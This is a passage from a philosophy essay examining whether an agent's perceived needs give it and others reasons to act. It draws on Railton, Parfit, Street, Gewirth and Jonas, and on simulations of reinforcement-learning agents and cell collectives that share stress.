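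On the strict reading of the first step, a sophisticated shmagent could fail to respond to gaps. She might only rank her options, as the man in the deckchair did, and still discuss her reasons with us. On the loose reading she couldn't fail to respond, but even a soap bubble responds to gaps in that sense, so we would learn nothing about what she has reason to do.

Leffler also worries about constitutivists who say only that we are under normative pressure to have a certain constitution, so it doesn't matter if we sometimes fall short of it. He argues that these views underdetermine the norms they are meant to explain. Witkowski and colleagues could adopt a similar view and say that agents *ought* to become creatures that respond to one another's stress. This may well be true, but they would still have to explain where this "ought" about what kind of agent to be comes from.

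Tiffany's dilemma is a bigger problem for the 2023 argument than for Korsgaard's. Korsgaard can say that she isn't talking about the thin kind of agency, and she offers an argument, however doubtful, that anyone who makes choices is committed to the categorical imperative. Witkowski and colleagues can't restrict agency in this way, because they need a notion thin enough to apply to a bacterium. Yet they also want it to support a norm as substantial as mutual respect between humans and technology.

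They could give up the claim that every agent has reasons and still keep the respect. Only agents capable of reasoning would then have duties, but those duties could extend to anything that responds to a gap, much as people have duties to dogs, which owe them nothing in return. This view would be coherent, but it would need an argument that one creature's gap gives a reason to another who notices it. The argument would have to show, for example, that the governor has a reason to help his prisoner because he notices that the prisoner wants to be warm.

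## Railton's thirsty traveller and naturalism about value

A prisoner who gets cold enough may stop wanting to be warm, because people with severe hypothermia sometimes feel hot and take off their clothes. To help such a man, the governor would have to wrap him in a blanket even though he was trying to undress. So perhaps the reason to help comes from what is good for the prisoner, and his wants matter mainly as a guide to it. Metaethical naturalists hold that facts about what is good are natural facts, which people can study as they study body temperature. If they are right, facts about an agent might settle what is good for it.

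Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, defends a view of this kind with the example of Lonnie, a miserable and homesick traveller in a foreign country. Lonnie has an upset stomach and craves a tall glass of milk, but he doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better, though he finds the thought of them distasteful. His target, the milk, therefore differs from what his welfare requires.

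### Lonnie-Plus

Railton imagines an improved Lonnie, "Lonnie-Plus", who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about Lonnie and his surroundings, and makes no mistakes about means to ends. What is good for Lonnie is, roughly, what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place. This may differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself as he is now. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no use for a guidebook, but he may well want Lonnie to buy one.

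More exactly, something is good for Lonnie if it would satisfy one of his "objective interests". Lonnie has an objective interest in clear fluids because of the facts about his body, tastes and circumstances that would lead Lonnie-Plus to recommend them. The recommendation itself doesn't make them good for him. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist might estimate a one-in-five chance that a lump of uranium will decay at a certain rate, but the uranium and the laws of physics make the chance one in five, not her estimate.

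Railton appeals to Lonnie-Plus, rather than to a good doctor who would give Lonnie the same advice, because he thinks a person's good must have some connection with what could move that person. If Lonnie learned that he would reject the milk once he understood his condition, he would presumably feel that this counted against drinking it, even if he still craved it.

One difficulty is that knowledge can change the person who acquires it. A Lonnie who could vividly picture everything that lives in tap water might not want to drink anything. Railton admits that improving Lonnie in this way may change the wants it is supposed to reveal. This would be more damaging if Lonnie-Plus's wants *made* things good, but it still makes him a less reliable adviser.

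### Learning from 7-Up

Suppose Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. Later he sees a sign for 7-Up in a shop window and, still wanting something familiar, buys two lukewarm bottles. He drinks several more that night and wakes up much better. He never works out why, but after a few similar trips he starts to want clear drinks when he is ill, and to avoid milk.

Railton thinks people's wants often move closer to their interests in this way, by trial and error and without much reflection. He expects some such mechanism to exist because creatures whose wants never adjusted to their needs would not have lasted long. He also thinks facts about a person's good can explain how well that person does. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear fluids from the start, drinks them and feels better. He does better than Lonnie because his wants fit his interests, even if only by luck. The two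 men's beliefs about their interests would not explain the difference, since Lonnie could be certain that milk was good for him and still feel awful after drinking it.

But the mechanism is unreliable. Most human evolution took place in conditions unlike ours, and upbringing can give people wants that harm them. Railton mentions sugar, which people keep eating more of even where they know it is bad for them. He thinks people can easily live their whole lives without recognising some of their most basic interests.

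### The gap as a symptom

Railton's account helps the 2023 argument. If he is right, facts about Lonnie's body and mind make it true that clear fluids are good for him, even if that conclusion doesn't follow from those facts by logic alone. The standard is also Lonnie's own, as the third step requires.

Railton even offers some support for the fourth step. On his instrumental view, reasons depend on an agent's ends, and he says it would be hard to make sense of someone who claimed to have ends but insisted that they gave him no grounds at all for action. On this view, unlike Korsgaard's, the governor has *some* reason to open the shutters. But if "reason" means only that an act would advance an agent's ends, we can still say that the governor should not open them.

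Lonnie's craving, however, does little to determine what he needs. He would still need fluids if he were dehydrated and had no craving, but not if he had the craving without the dehydration, in which case a glass of milk might do him no harm. He is right that something is wrong with him but mistaken about what would fix it. His sense of a gap is therefore evidence about his welfare, but it can be misleading.

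A defender might point to another gap, between the water in Lonnie's body and the water he needs. But he doesn't perceive this gap, and the original claim was about a *perceived* mismatch. We also identified the gap by asking what he needs, so it can't explain why the water is good for him.

A better reply is that Lonnie's wants and tastes are among the facts that Lonnie-Plus takes into account. If he likes 7-Up and hates mineral water, the 7-Up is probably better for him. So some of an agent's gaps help determine its welfare, along with many facts the agent may know nothing about.

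### Counting everyone

So far this account covers only what is good for Lonnie. It doesn't imply that the hotel porter ought to bring him a drink. To get from one person's good to moral rightness, Railton asks what would be rational if we knew all the facts and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. The closer an act comes to meeting this standard, the more right it is.

In the room with the varnish, we would have to compare the woman's interest in warmth with her flatmate's interest in breathing. Railton suggests asking whether it would matter more to me to be warm if I were her or to breathe easily if I were him. He has to assume that fully informed people would mostly give the same answer, which he calls a "rather strong thesis". The assumption is plausible in this case, but much less so when one person wants quiet and another wants to practise the trumpet.

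Railton accepts that an individual may do better by ignoring other people, so he can't justify counting everyone equally by appealing to each person's own rationality. He relies partly on how people use moral judgements, which is to assess conduct that affects several people's interests without simply favouring the strongest. He also thinks his standard helps to explain history. A society that neglects a group's interests has a potential for unrest, even if everyone in it believes it is just. The group may eventually demand better treatment, as people did in revolts against feudalism and in campaigns for the vote. Railton doesn't claim that progress is inevitable, and points out that plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

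The appeal to history is the weaker of these supports. Unrest depends on a group's power to make trouble as well as on how badly others treat it. Weighting each group's interests by its ability to revolt might explain the same events better, but nobody would call the result morality. Railton notes that children and future generations cannot mobilise, so other people have to take up their interests. His case for *equal* weight therefore rests mostly on the ordinary idea of a moral point of view, which is a respectable basis but doesn't come from facts about what an agent is.

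It is also unclear how far Railton's standard could extend beyond people. He says the value he is describing is human value and exists only because humans do. We can perhaps imagine a better-informed dog, but a bacterium that understood chemistry and could reflect on its circumstances would hardly be a bacterium any more, so we can't use "Bacterium-Plus" to work out what is good for a bacterium. A naturalist could appeal to self-maintenance instead, but would then face the difficulties raised by the swimming *E. coli*.

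Railton also separates having a moral duty from having a reason to fulfil it. He borrows Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it pays. The knave can say, "Yes, my attitude is unjust," and add, "But what is that to me?", without misunderstanding justice. Suppose a man has confused two people he met years ago, and so has contradictory beliefs about one of them. He logically ought not to hold both beliefs, but he may have no good reason to spend an afternoon searching his memory for the mistake. Similarly, the knave morally ought to be honest even if honesty would serve none of his ends. Railton's theory can therefore supply the ethics in the fifth step of the 2023 argument, but not the authoritative reasons that were supposed to lead to that step.

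### Moore's open question

The British philosopher G. E. Moore thought that every definition of this kind was bound to fail. At the beginning of the twentieth century he accused naturalists of a "naturalistic fallacy", which, as *The Many Moral Realisms* (2014) explains, is the attempt to define moral terms that are simple and unanalysable. The hedonist, who says that goodness is just pleasure, was one of his examples. Moore's argument against the hedonist goes roughly like this:

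1. If "good" meant the same as "pleasant", then "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?"
2. But it is a sensible question, and someone who understands both words can wonder about the answer.
3. So "good" doesn't mean "pleasant".
4. The same goes for every other natural property, so goodness isn't a natural property at all.

We can ask the same sort of question about Lonnie. Someone might accept that a fully informed Lonnie would want himself to drink the water, but still wonder whether the water would be good for him. Railton agrees that nobody can close such questions, because nobody can prove a definition. But he thinks some are less disturbing than others, and that we should judge a definition by how well it fits our use of the word and whether it helps us explain anything.

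Many naturalists reply that Moore's last step doesn't follow. A child who understands the word "water" can still wonder whether water is H₂O. This shows that "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, but chemists discovered that they refer to the same substance. Perhaps goodness is likewise a natural property, and people can understand the word "good" without knowing which property it is.

The naturalist has to explain how "good" or "right" refers to one natural property and not another. On a popular account, "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O is the stuff that has generally caused people to use the word. Moral words might likewise refer to whatever properties regulate how we use them.

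### Moral Twin Earth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps, which its inhabitants call "water", is a different compound. If a visitor from Earth says water is H₂O and a local says it isn't, both are right, because they are talking about different liquids.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons invented a moral version of the story. McPherson counts it and the open question argument as the two most influential objections to realist accounts of what moral words mean. Suppose that on Earth the word "right" tracks how acts affect everybody's interests, much as Railton proposes, while on Moral Twin Earth it tracks something like Kant's rules. An Earthling and a Twin consider a sheriff who could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. The Earthling says it would be right to frame him, and the Twin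 says it would be wrong. If "right" worked like "water", they would be talking about different properties and could both be correct. But as *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) points out, it seems obvious that they disagree about a single moral question. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman 2014) explains why this threatens naturalist realism. Naturalist realists think that natural facts entail the moral ones, yet their theory of meaning seems to imply that moral facts could differ between two worlds with no relevant natural difference.

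David Copp tried to answer for the naturalists, but Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, replied that his attempt only made the difficulties clearer. Elliott and Isserow defend *analytic* naturalism, on which the connection between moral and natural facts is a matter of meaning, and argue that disagreement between communities raises no special problem for it. If "right" means something like "whatever best settles conflicts of interest in a way that everyone could defend", people on both planets might mean the same thing by it, and at least one side is wrong about which acts fit the description. Moore would ask how a definition could be true by meaning and still leave room for doubt, but some mathematical truths of this sort took centuries to prove.

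Another answer is that people can disagree about what to do even when they mean different things. One hiker says the left path is shorter, and her friend says the right path is prettier. Both may be correct, but they still have to settle which way to walk. Similarly, the Earthling and the Twin could both speak truly and still give the sheriff conflicting advice.

This answer explains the disagreement, but it raises a new problem for anyone who has to act. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Timothy Williamson's 2025 work, imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything that is right and everything that is right in the Twins' sense, but still has to decide which to consult. The comments call this "widening the open question" and argue that Williamson notices the practical conflict between the communities but not what it means for someone deliberating.

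Lonnie could be in a similar position. Suppose we tell him that he is disposed to get milk and that he would want water if he knew more. He would then know what should be, for him, in both senses, but he would still have to choose a drink. An agent with perfect knowledge of its gaps would have the same problem, so deciding well must require more than knowing about them.

A naturalist can fairly say that non-naturalists face this problem too. Whatever facts a person has, she must still make the decision herself. If we told the visitor that one of the two properties was also a special, non-natural kind of goodness, she would have one more fact to consider and would still have to act.

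### The poisoned wine

Derek Parfit thought that naturalists leave out a special kind of fact. *Parfit on Reasons and Normative Facts* (2009) quotes his example of a glass of poisoned wine. That your wine is poisoned is a natural fact, and it gives you a reason not to drink. Parfit held that the further fact *that* the poison gives you this reason is normative and not natural, and that it is easy to overlook.

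So he didn't deny that natural facts give people reasons. He objected that naturalists point to the poison and think they have explained what it is for the poison to count against drinking. Similarly, Lonnie's dehydration gives him a reason to drink water, but a doctor could describe the dehydration completely without mentioning that it is a reason.

Parfit concluded that no normative fact could turn out to be a natural one. According to Bedke's *What Normativity Cannot Be* (2020), Parfit compared the suggestion to identifying rivers with sonnets, or heat with a shade of blue. We don't need to investigate these identities to know that they are false. Enoch likewise says that normative facts are "just too different" from natural ones.

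This reaction is some evidence against naturalism, but it is hardly decisive. Heat and the motion of molecules must once have seemed quite different too, yet physicists concluded that they are the same thing. Parfit's supporters can answer that some differences do rule out an identity, as the sonnet example shows. But we understand what sonnets and rivers are much better than we understand what a reason is, which remains one of the most disputed questions in philosophy.

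One might also ask what the extra, non-natural fact is for, if the poison already gives you the reason. *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* answers that non-natural properties "mark" which natural properties it is correct to respond to, and that nobody is supposed to respond to the non-natural properties themselves. A sensible person would therefore put the glass down because of the poison, without thinking about non-natural properties at all.

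The 2023 argument depends on something like the second fact, that the gap gives the agent a reason. Parfit would say that no description of the gap could include this fact, while Railton would look for it among the natural facts about what matters to the agent. But both could say that Lonnie should drink the water because he is dehydrated. His craving for milk is not a source of value, whichever of them is right about naturalism.

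### Street and the coherent Caligula

In *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, Tanyi observes that Parfit held two separate views, that normativity isn't natural and that a person's reasons don't come from their own attitudes. Sharon Street rejects the second view, and her alternative fits much better with an argument that starts from how things should be *for an agent*.

Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defends a form of constructivism based on the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values some things. Its central idea, according to Schwartz and Velasco (2018) in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, is that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. To find out what Lonnie has reason to do, we begin with what he values, add the facts, and work out what follows. He presumably values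 his health more than a glass of milk, so from his own point of view he should drink the water. Street can therefore agree with Railton that Lonnie is making a mistake without realising it.

Korsgaard thinks that every practical standpoint contains a commitment to morality. Street thinks that this depends on the values the agent starts with. Her most famous example is an "ideally coherent" Caligula, named after the Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty. He values torturing people for fun above everything else, knows all the facts, reasons perfectly, and has no other values that give him cause to stop. On Street's view, he has every reason to go on torturing people.

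Street turns this example, which most people take as a refutation, against those who believe in values independent of anybody's attitudes. She argues that there are countless coherent sets of values, including those of Caligula and of someone who cares only about counting blades of grass. If just one set matched the independent truth, we would probably have the wrong values, just as people who buy a lottery ticket will probably lose. *Moral Lottery* (2011) quotes this argument and replies that we give lottery tickets equal chances because we know how the draw works. We have no similar knowledge that would justify treating "torture is good" as being as likely to be true as "torture is bad".

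This seems right, but Caligula could make the same speech in favour of torture. So someone who defends independent values has to rely on some moral convictions from the start, and can't expect to argue Caligula out of his. This doesn't show that his values are as likely to be true as ours.

Caligula can respond to a gap without having a good reason to close it, so the observation that the 2023 argument starts from doesn't imply that he has a good reason to torture people. But if the fourth step rests only on the gap being the agent's own, then it does imply this, as it did with the governor. It would also give Lonnie a reason to drink the milk. The step would then be even less demanding than Street's view, which at least requires an agent's reasons to fit with the facts and with the agent's other values.

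Witkowski and colleagues might say that Caligula has a reason but that his victims' pain outweighs it. On Street's view, their pain can't outweigh anything for him unless he cares about it. If their pain counts whether or not he cares, then some reasons don't depend on the agent's own gaps, and these would be the reasons that matter for ethics.

They could also follow Railton. He admits that some people may be made so that unappealing things are essential to their flourishing, so torturing people might even be good for Caligula. It would still be wrong, because his victims' interests count as much as his. But like the knave, he might have no reason to care that it was wrong.

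Or they could accept the conclusion about Caligula, as Street does, and add that the rest of us have excellent reasons to lock him up. This is consistent, and perhaps less shocking than it sounds, since we would treat him much the same way whichever theory was true. But it makes respect for others depend on what each agent happens to value, and an ethics for every possible mixture of organism and machine would have to cover agents whose values give them no reason to respect others.

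## From one's own need to another's: Gewirth, Jonas and two simulations

Caligula knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and knowing it only encourages him. If such a man is possible, an agent can be very good at closing its own gaps and fully aware of everyone else's without wanting to help anybody. The fifth step of the 2023 argument, that one agent's reasons also apply to other agents, therefore needs separate support.

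Someone might try to show that agents *come to* respond to each other's gaps, or that an agent who ignores other people's gaps is making a mistake. The first claim is about causes, which researchers can study in animals or simulate on a computer. It doesn't establish the second, though the two are easy to confuse. Nearly every child who grows up in Lyon comes to speak French, but a child there who spoke only Dutch would not be making a mistake.

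### Watching a partner starve

Brown capuchin monkeys will sometimes share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) turned this into a simple game to find out what an artificial agent needs before it will share.

The game has two agents, each with either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. One agent, the "Possessor", has all the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to the "Partner", which can only wait. A run ends when either agent has stayed low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

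Like the thirsty rat, the Possessor learns from a reward equal to the drop in its drive. Its drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor and trained each one 20 times.

| Version | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts towards its own | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Hardly ever to share |
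| Cognitive | Yes | No | Hardly ever to share |
| Affective | No | Yes | To share often, whether or not the Partner was low |
| Full | Yes | Yes | To share more when the Partner was low |

In the affective and full versions, the Possessor's drive is

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

Runs stayed short when the Possessor could only watch the Partner, and became long when the Partner's hunger added to its own drive.

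Watching made no difference because a Possessor whose reward depends only on its own energy takes a small risk by passing food and gets nothing in return. If it eats at every step, its energy is always high. If it passes food instead, it has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low energy, which reduces its reward by about 2.94. It regains this by eating at the next step, so with the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, the net loss from a drop is only about 0.03. The Possessor also loses nothing if the Partner starves and the run ends, because an agent whose energy stays high earns no further reward however long it lives.

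With coupling, if the Possessor is high and the Partner is low, passing food now earns 1.47 at once, against an average loss of about 0.29 from the Possessor's own risk. If both are low, eating earns 2.94 and passing earns 1.47, so the Possessor does best to eat first and share afterwards.

The cognitive Possessor has the sort of outward-facing sensor that Doctor and colleagues describe, but it still lets the Partner starve. The full version, which may be closer to what they meant, does help. The important change in that version is in what counts as the Possessor's own trouble. Better sensors only make its help more accurate.

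The game may not be a fair test of self-interest, because the Partner can never feed the other agent in return. Yoshida and Man also built a two-dimensional field in which both agents move about and collect food. An agent is stranded if its energy falls too low or if it has an accident, which has a small chance of happening at every step. Only the other agent can then rescue it, so each would benefit from a partner willing to help. Agents that could only see each other's need still didn't learn to help. When Yoshida and Man coupled the agents, one fetched a food pellet and carried it to its stranded partner. This doesn't show that self-interested agents never learn to trade favours, since people plainly do.

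### Reading a face

Real animals can't read each other's energy levels directly. In a sequel, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave each agent a sort of face, made up of five numbers that vary with its energy. The Possessor sees its own face and knows its own energy, so it can learn to work out the energy from the face. It then applies what it has learned to the Partner's face, which is produced by the same fixed formula.

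They tested this in a row of five squares, with the food at one end and the Partner trapped at the other. Pairs with a coupled Possessor that had learned to read faces lasted between 2,147 and 2,812 steps on average, depending on the version. Pairs in which the Possessor only observed lasted between 295 and 368. An agent that starts at its set point of 0 and never eats lasts about 333 steps, because each agent uses 0.003 units of energy per step and the run ends if its level falls to about −1. A Partner whose Possessor only observed therefore did about as well as it would have alone.

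Yoshida and Man also tried coupled Possessors that had never learned to read faces and were in effect guessing. To their surprise, these pairs still lasted between 1,125 and 1,628 steps. This did not happen in the simpler food-sharing game, and they think it needs further experiments. But in this case, at least, an agent that had a stake in the Partner's condition but a poor idea of it helped more than an accurate observer with no stake.

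The method works because both agents have the same kind of face. If the Partner's expressions had meant the opposite of the Possessor's, a Possessor that interpreted them by its own would presumably have mistaken hunger for fullness. This matters for an ethics meant to cover every mixture of organism and machine, because a person who judges an octopus or a robot by her own expressions may make serious mistakes even if she wants to help.

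A more basic limitation is that the Possessor shared the Partner's hunger because Yoshida and Man wrote the 0.5 into its drive. Training taught it only how to act on that drive. If they had written −0.5, the Possessor would have done better whenever the Partner was hungry, and the same training would have taught it to keep the Partner hungry.

The Possessor also had no way to escape the coupling. Suppose it had a third action, "look away", that permanently removed the Partner's drive from its own. When the Partner was hungry, looking away would reduce the Possessor's drive as much as passing food does, and the Possessor would never have to share again. A Possessor that learned to maximise its reward would look away, like the flatmate who shuts the door on the woman's shivering.

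### Cells that make way

Michael Levin, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, has tested the idea of shared stress in a model of a growing embryo. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* (Shreesha and Levin, 2024) begins with a cell that is in the wrong place and has to move. Its neighbours are already where they belong, so they have no reason to let it through. But if the misplaced cell leaks the molecules that signal stress, its neighbours may start moving too, which may make room for it. Shreesha and Levin call this "a kind of implicit altruism", because each cell is only trying to lower its own stress.

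Shreesha and Levin simulated an embryo as a grid of black and white cells that should form a smiling face but start out scrambled. A cell is under stress if its colour is wrong for its position. Stressed cells move by swapping places with other stressed cells, and correctly placed cells block their way. In some embryos, a blocked cell can share its stress with the cells in front of it, which then open a temporary channel for it. In others, cells can move but can't share stress, and in "hardwired" embryos they can't move at all. Populations of each type evolved for 1,000 generations. In each generation, the best tenth survived and their mutated copies refilled the population.

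On a grid of 30 by 30 cells, the populations that shared stress formed a perfect face after about 400 generations. By the end, the hardwired populations had reached a fitness of 0.975, and those that moved without sharing only 0.91. Moving had given this last group an early lead, but the group relied on it and hardly improved its genes. On a grid of 50 by 50, no population finished the face in 1,000 generations, and those that shared stress were still climbing back to the level of the hardwired ones. Shreesha and Levin expect the sharing populations to pull ahead with more time, as they did on smaller grids, but lacked the computing power to check.

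This model, too, suggests that detecting trouble isn't enough. Even in the embryos without sharing, correctly placed cells check their neighbours for stress and signal for a replacement when they find a stressed cell, but they don't let the replacement through.

Sharing stress removes the obstruction, though perhaps not in the way "altruism" suggests. The original idea was that a neighbour moves because it now feels stress of its own. In the simulation, a cell that receives the signal just follows a rule and opens the channel, which Shreesha and Levin themselves call "coercion". The results therefore show that an embryo does better if its cells make way for each other, but not that shared stress would make a cell willing to do so.

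These cells also lose nothing by making way, because they keep their places. They are all working towards the same face, so their aims don't conflict. People's aims conflict much more. When the flatmate stops varnishing so that the woman can shut the window, his chair stays unfinished.

Shreesha and Levin also report that sharing stress enlarges a cell's "cognitive light cone", the range of what it cares about. They measured the greatest distance at which one cell knocked another out of position, which was about 30 units at the start of development with sharing and 5 without. This seems to measure influence rather than care, since a cell could displace distant cells without caring about them.

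Another of their tests raises a difficulty for anyone who does want to help. They mapped the stress in developing embryos to see whether an observer could work out the target shape. In an embryo forming a thumbs-up sign, the map came to look slightly more like the target, but in one forming a face it came to look less like it. They concluded that an observer who didn't already know the target probably couldn't identify it from the stress alone. Similarly, someone who shares a stranger's distress may still not know what the stranger needs.

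Neither simulation shows that agents *ought* to share each other's stress. Coupling kept the Partner alive and helped the cells form a face, but researchers chose these outcomes as the measure of success. A Possessor that eats every meal while the Partner starves makes no mistake by its own standard. To show that it is wrong, we would need another standard that it is bound to accept.

### What every agent needs

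The American philosopher Alan Gewirth offered such a standard in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose and thinks about what this involves has to respect other agents. Following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, we can put his argument like this:

1. I act for some purpose, which I regard as good.
2. I can't achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
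3. So I must hold that other people ought not to take them from me, which is to claim a right to them.
4. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
5. So I must accept that every other agent has the same right.

"Good" in the first step means only worth achieving by the agent's own criteria, which need not be moral. A burglar regards getting into the house as good in this sense. Freedom is controlling what one does by one's own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and food, but also whatever keeps or increases a person's ability to act, such as not being the victim of theft, or having an education. The burglar needs freedom and well-being as much as a mountaineer or a tomato grower does.

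Gewirth concluded that everyone should act in accordance with the rights of the people their actions affect, as well as with their own. This sometimes means helping them. If a person can't secure her freedom or well-being by her own efforts, someone who could do it for her without a comparable loss to himself ought to.

The argument improves on the 2023 one in two ways. Each step describes what an agent must *hold*, so the argument doesn't deduce rights from the fact that people are agents and doesn't break Hume's Law. The conclusion is like "the cell should be freezing according to the governor", except that it is supposed to be true according to everyone. In reply to his critics, Gewirth stressed that an agent could reject it only "on pain of contradiction".

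Gewirth's argument also starts from what agents need whatever their targets are. The governor's wish for a cold cell therefore has no special standing, since he can act without one. But the prisoner needs his health to do anything at all, and the governor could protect it by closing the shutters. Gewirth's conclusion is clearly right about this case, so it matters a great deal whether his argument establishes it.

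### Does needing something give me a right to it?

Most critics accept that agents need freedom and well-being but deny that this commits agents to claiming a right to them. Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out that claiming a right to something is different from claiming to need it. If I have a right to something, others ought not to stop me from having it, at least if nothing else is relevant, but this doesn't follow from my needing it, however badly. A person who claims a right because of some feature must grant the same right to anyone else with that feature, whereas merely saying that she needs something doesn't commit her to granting anyone anything.

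Suppose two men are in the sea after a shipwreck with a plank that will hold only one of them. Each needs the plank to go on living, and so to go on acting. Each could sincerely say "I must have it" and fight for it without thinking the other man wrong to fight back, and neither would be contradicting himself.

MacIntyre also argued that nobody can claim a right unless their society already has rules that make such claims possible, just as nobody can present a cheque in a society without money. This objection is less convincing. Gewirth replied that people can have the idea of a right without having a word for it. He could also leave the word out, because the third step needs only the thought that others *ought not* to interfere. A slave in a society that recognised no rights for slaves could surely have that thought about his master, and he would be correct. The critics doubt that he must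 have it just because he is an agent.

Gewirth thought an agent must hold that others ought to leave him his freedom. If I deny this, I accept that they may take my freedom away, and I can't accept that if I regard it as something I must have. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), replies that this assumes I am making rules in the first place. If I were, I would certainly not make one that let other people interfere with me, but I might make no rule either way. A legal code's silence about something may amount to permission, because the law could have forbidden it. Where there is no law, silence neither permits nor forbids anything. Williams quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down.

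Williams adds that if wanting my freedom entitled me to make a rule against interfering with it, I could apparently make one against interfering with *any* of my projects, since I want those to succeed too and that is why I wanted freedom. Gewirth can fairly reply that I can give up mountaineering and still act, but I can't act without any freedom. This makes freedom a more serious need than any single project, but it doesn't turn a need into a right, as the men with the plank show.

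Kantians might say I should see myself as one agent among many and ask which rules all of us could accept. Williams thinks this is a good question for someone who already cares about justice, but that reason alone doesn't oblige anyone else to ask it. The governor has the keys and the guards, and he doesn't expect ever to be a prisoner. We want to know what he should do in that position. Williams objects to asking instead what the governor would do if he were "a rational agent and no more", since nobody could be only that.

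Williams thinks that stepping back from one's desires doesn't by itself lead to impartiality, even though reflection on beliefs is impartial. If I ask myself whether strontium is a metal, the answer has nothing to do with me, and anybody with my evidence should reach the same one. Williams thinks such reflection is impartial because it seeks the truth, not because it involves stepping back. When the governor wonders what to do, he is deciding what *he* will bring about. He can step back from his wish for a cold cell and examine it, but he still has it, and reflection alone hasn't given him an interest in the prisoner.

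This is persuasive, though it probably won't convince someone who believes there are truths about what people have reason to do. On that view, the governor is also looking for the truth, and his own wishes may not settle it. But then his deliberation leads him to the prisoner's interests only if they really do give him a reason, which is what the argument from his own needs was supposed to show.

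### Albert, Brenda and two kings

Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's most persistent defender, argues in *Williams' False Dilemma* that Williams presents Gewirth with a false choice. He thinks Williams assumes that a reason must depend either on what makes someone a particular person, in which case it doesn't extend to others, or on what all agents have in common, in which case it applies only to phantoms. Beyleveld replies that nobody can be a particular agent without being an agent. A man named Albert, with all his peculiarities, has to think of himself as an agent to understand himself at all.

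Beyleveld then argues that Albert must accept that he ought to defend the conditions of his own agency against unwanted interference. Otherwise, he would fail to understand what it is for him to be an agent. This requirement applies to Albert because he is an agent, not because he is Albert. Brenda is an agent too, so she ought to defend the conditions of her agency for the same reason. Since the two requirements have the same basis, Beyleveld concludes that both agents are bound by both, and so Albert must defend Brenda's agency as well as his own.

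Beyleveld is right that real people are agents and that some requirements may apply to them for that reason, but his conclusion doesn't seem to follow. In chess, each player ought to protect her own king simply because she is a player. Each can see that the requirement applies to the other on the same basis, but White has no reason to protect Black's king. Similarly, Albert can agree that Brenda ought to defend her agency for the same reason that he ought to defend his, and still leave her to defend it herself.

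A defender could rightly point out that agency, unlike chess, isn't a contest. This explains why Albert often *can* help Brenda without harming himself, but it doesn't show that he contradicts himself if he doesn't help her. For that, Beyleveld needs the principle that agents must treat each other's necessary commitments as their own, which he holds to be true by analysis. Anyone who accepts that principle already accepts that Brenda's needs have a claim on Albert.

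Even if Gewirth's argument succeeded, it would cover only some of the agents in the 2023 paper. Neither a bacterium nor the Possessor makes claims, so neither can be inconsistent in making them. Gewirth's conclusion also protects only those who are agents or can be expected to become agents. This includes a healthy baby, but apparently only because she will grow up to have plans. Most people would think a crying baby gives them a reason to act because of how she is now.

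### Jonas and the newborn

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied with Heidegger, began his argument with the baby. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, is probably the closest earlier attempt at what Witkowski and colleagues have in mind, since it tries to base ethics on what living things are.

Jonas was worried about technology. Young explains in *Hans Jonas* that Jonas thought earlier ethics dealt with how to treat one's neighbours and offered little guidance to people whose machines could ruin the earth for those not yet born. He wanted to base an ethics of responsibility for the future on objective facts, so he had to reject the view that nature contains only matter and no values. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* describes how he proposed a new theory of nature as the basis for his ethics.

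On this theory, purposes exist wherever there is life. A stone goes on existing without doing anything, but an organism must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or die. So it is not indifferent to whether it exists. Jonas describes this as life affirming itself against non-being. Up to this point, his account resembles that of the enactivists, whom he influenced.

He then claims that having purposes is *itself* good, which they mostly avoid saying. Particular purposes may be bad, but Jonas thinks a world with purposes is better than one without any. He regards this as self-evident, and supports it by arguing that nobody can consistently deny it. A person who hopes to be free of all desires, for instance, has made this freedom his purpose.

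That argument has the same weakness as the appeal to inescapability against the shmagent. Someone who thinks it would be better if nothing had purposes has to act on a purpose while he lives, but that doesn't show he is wrong.

The claim might still be true. Many people would feel that something of value had gone if all life on earth died out, even if no creature suffered. But the value of purposes in general would not explain what we owe to anyone in particular. If all that mattered were that beings with purposes exist, nothing would be lost when one baby died and another was born. Parents would find this monstrous, because they owed their care to the baby who died.

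Jonas's example of the newborn is more convincing than his theory of purposes, and I think the example doesn't depend on the theory. A newborn is helpless and will soon die if nobody looks after her. Jonas holds that just by breathing she addresses an "ought" to the people around her, that they should take care of her. In his view, they can see this by looking at her, without inferring it from a principle. He thinks "is" and "ought" plainly coincide here.

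### Does everyone hear the same cry?

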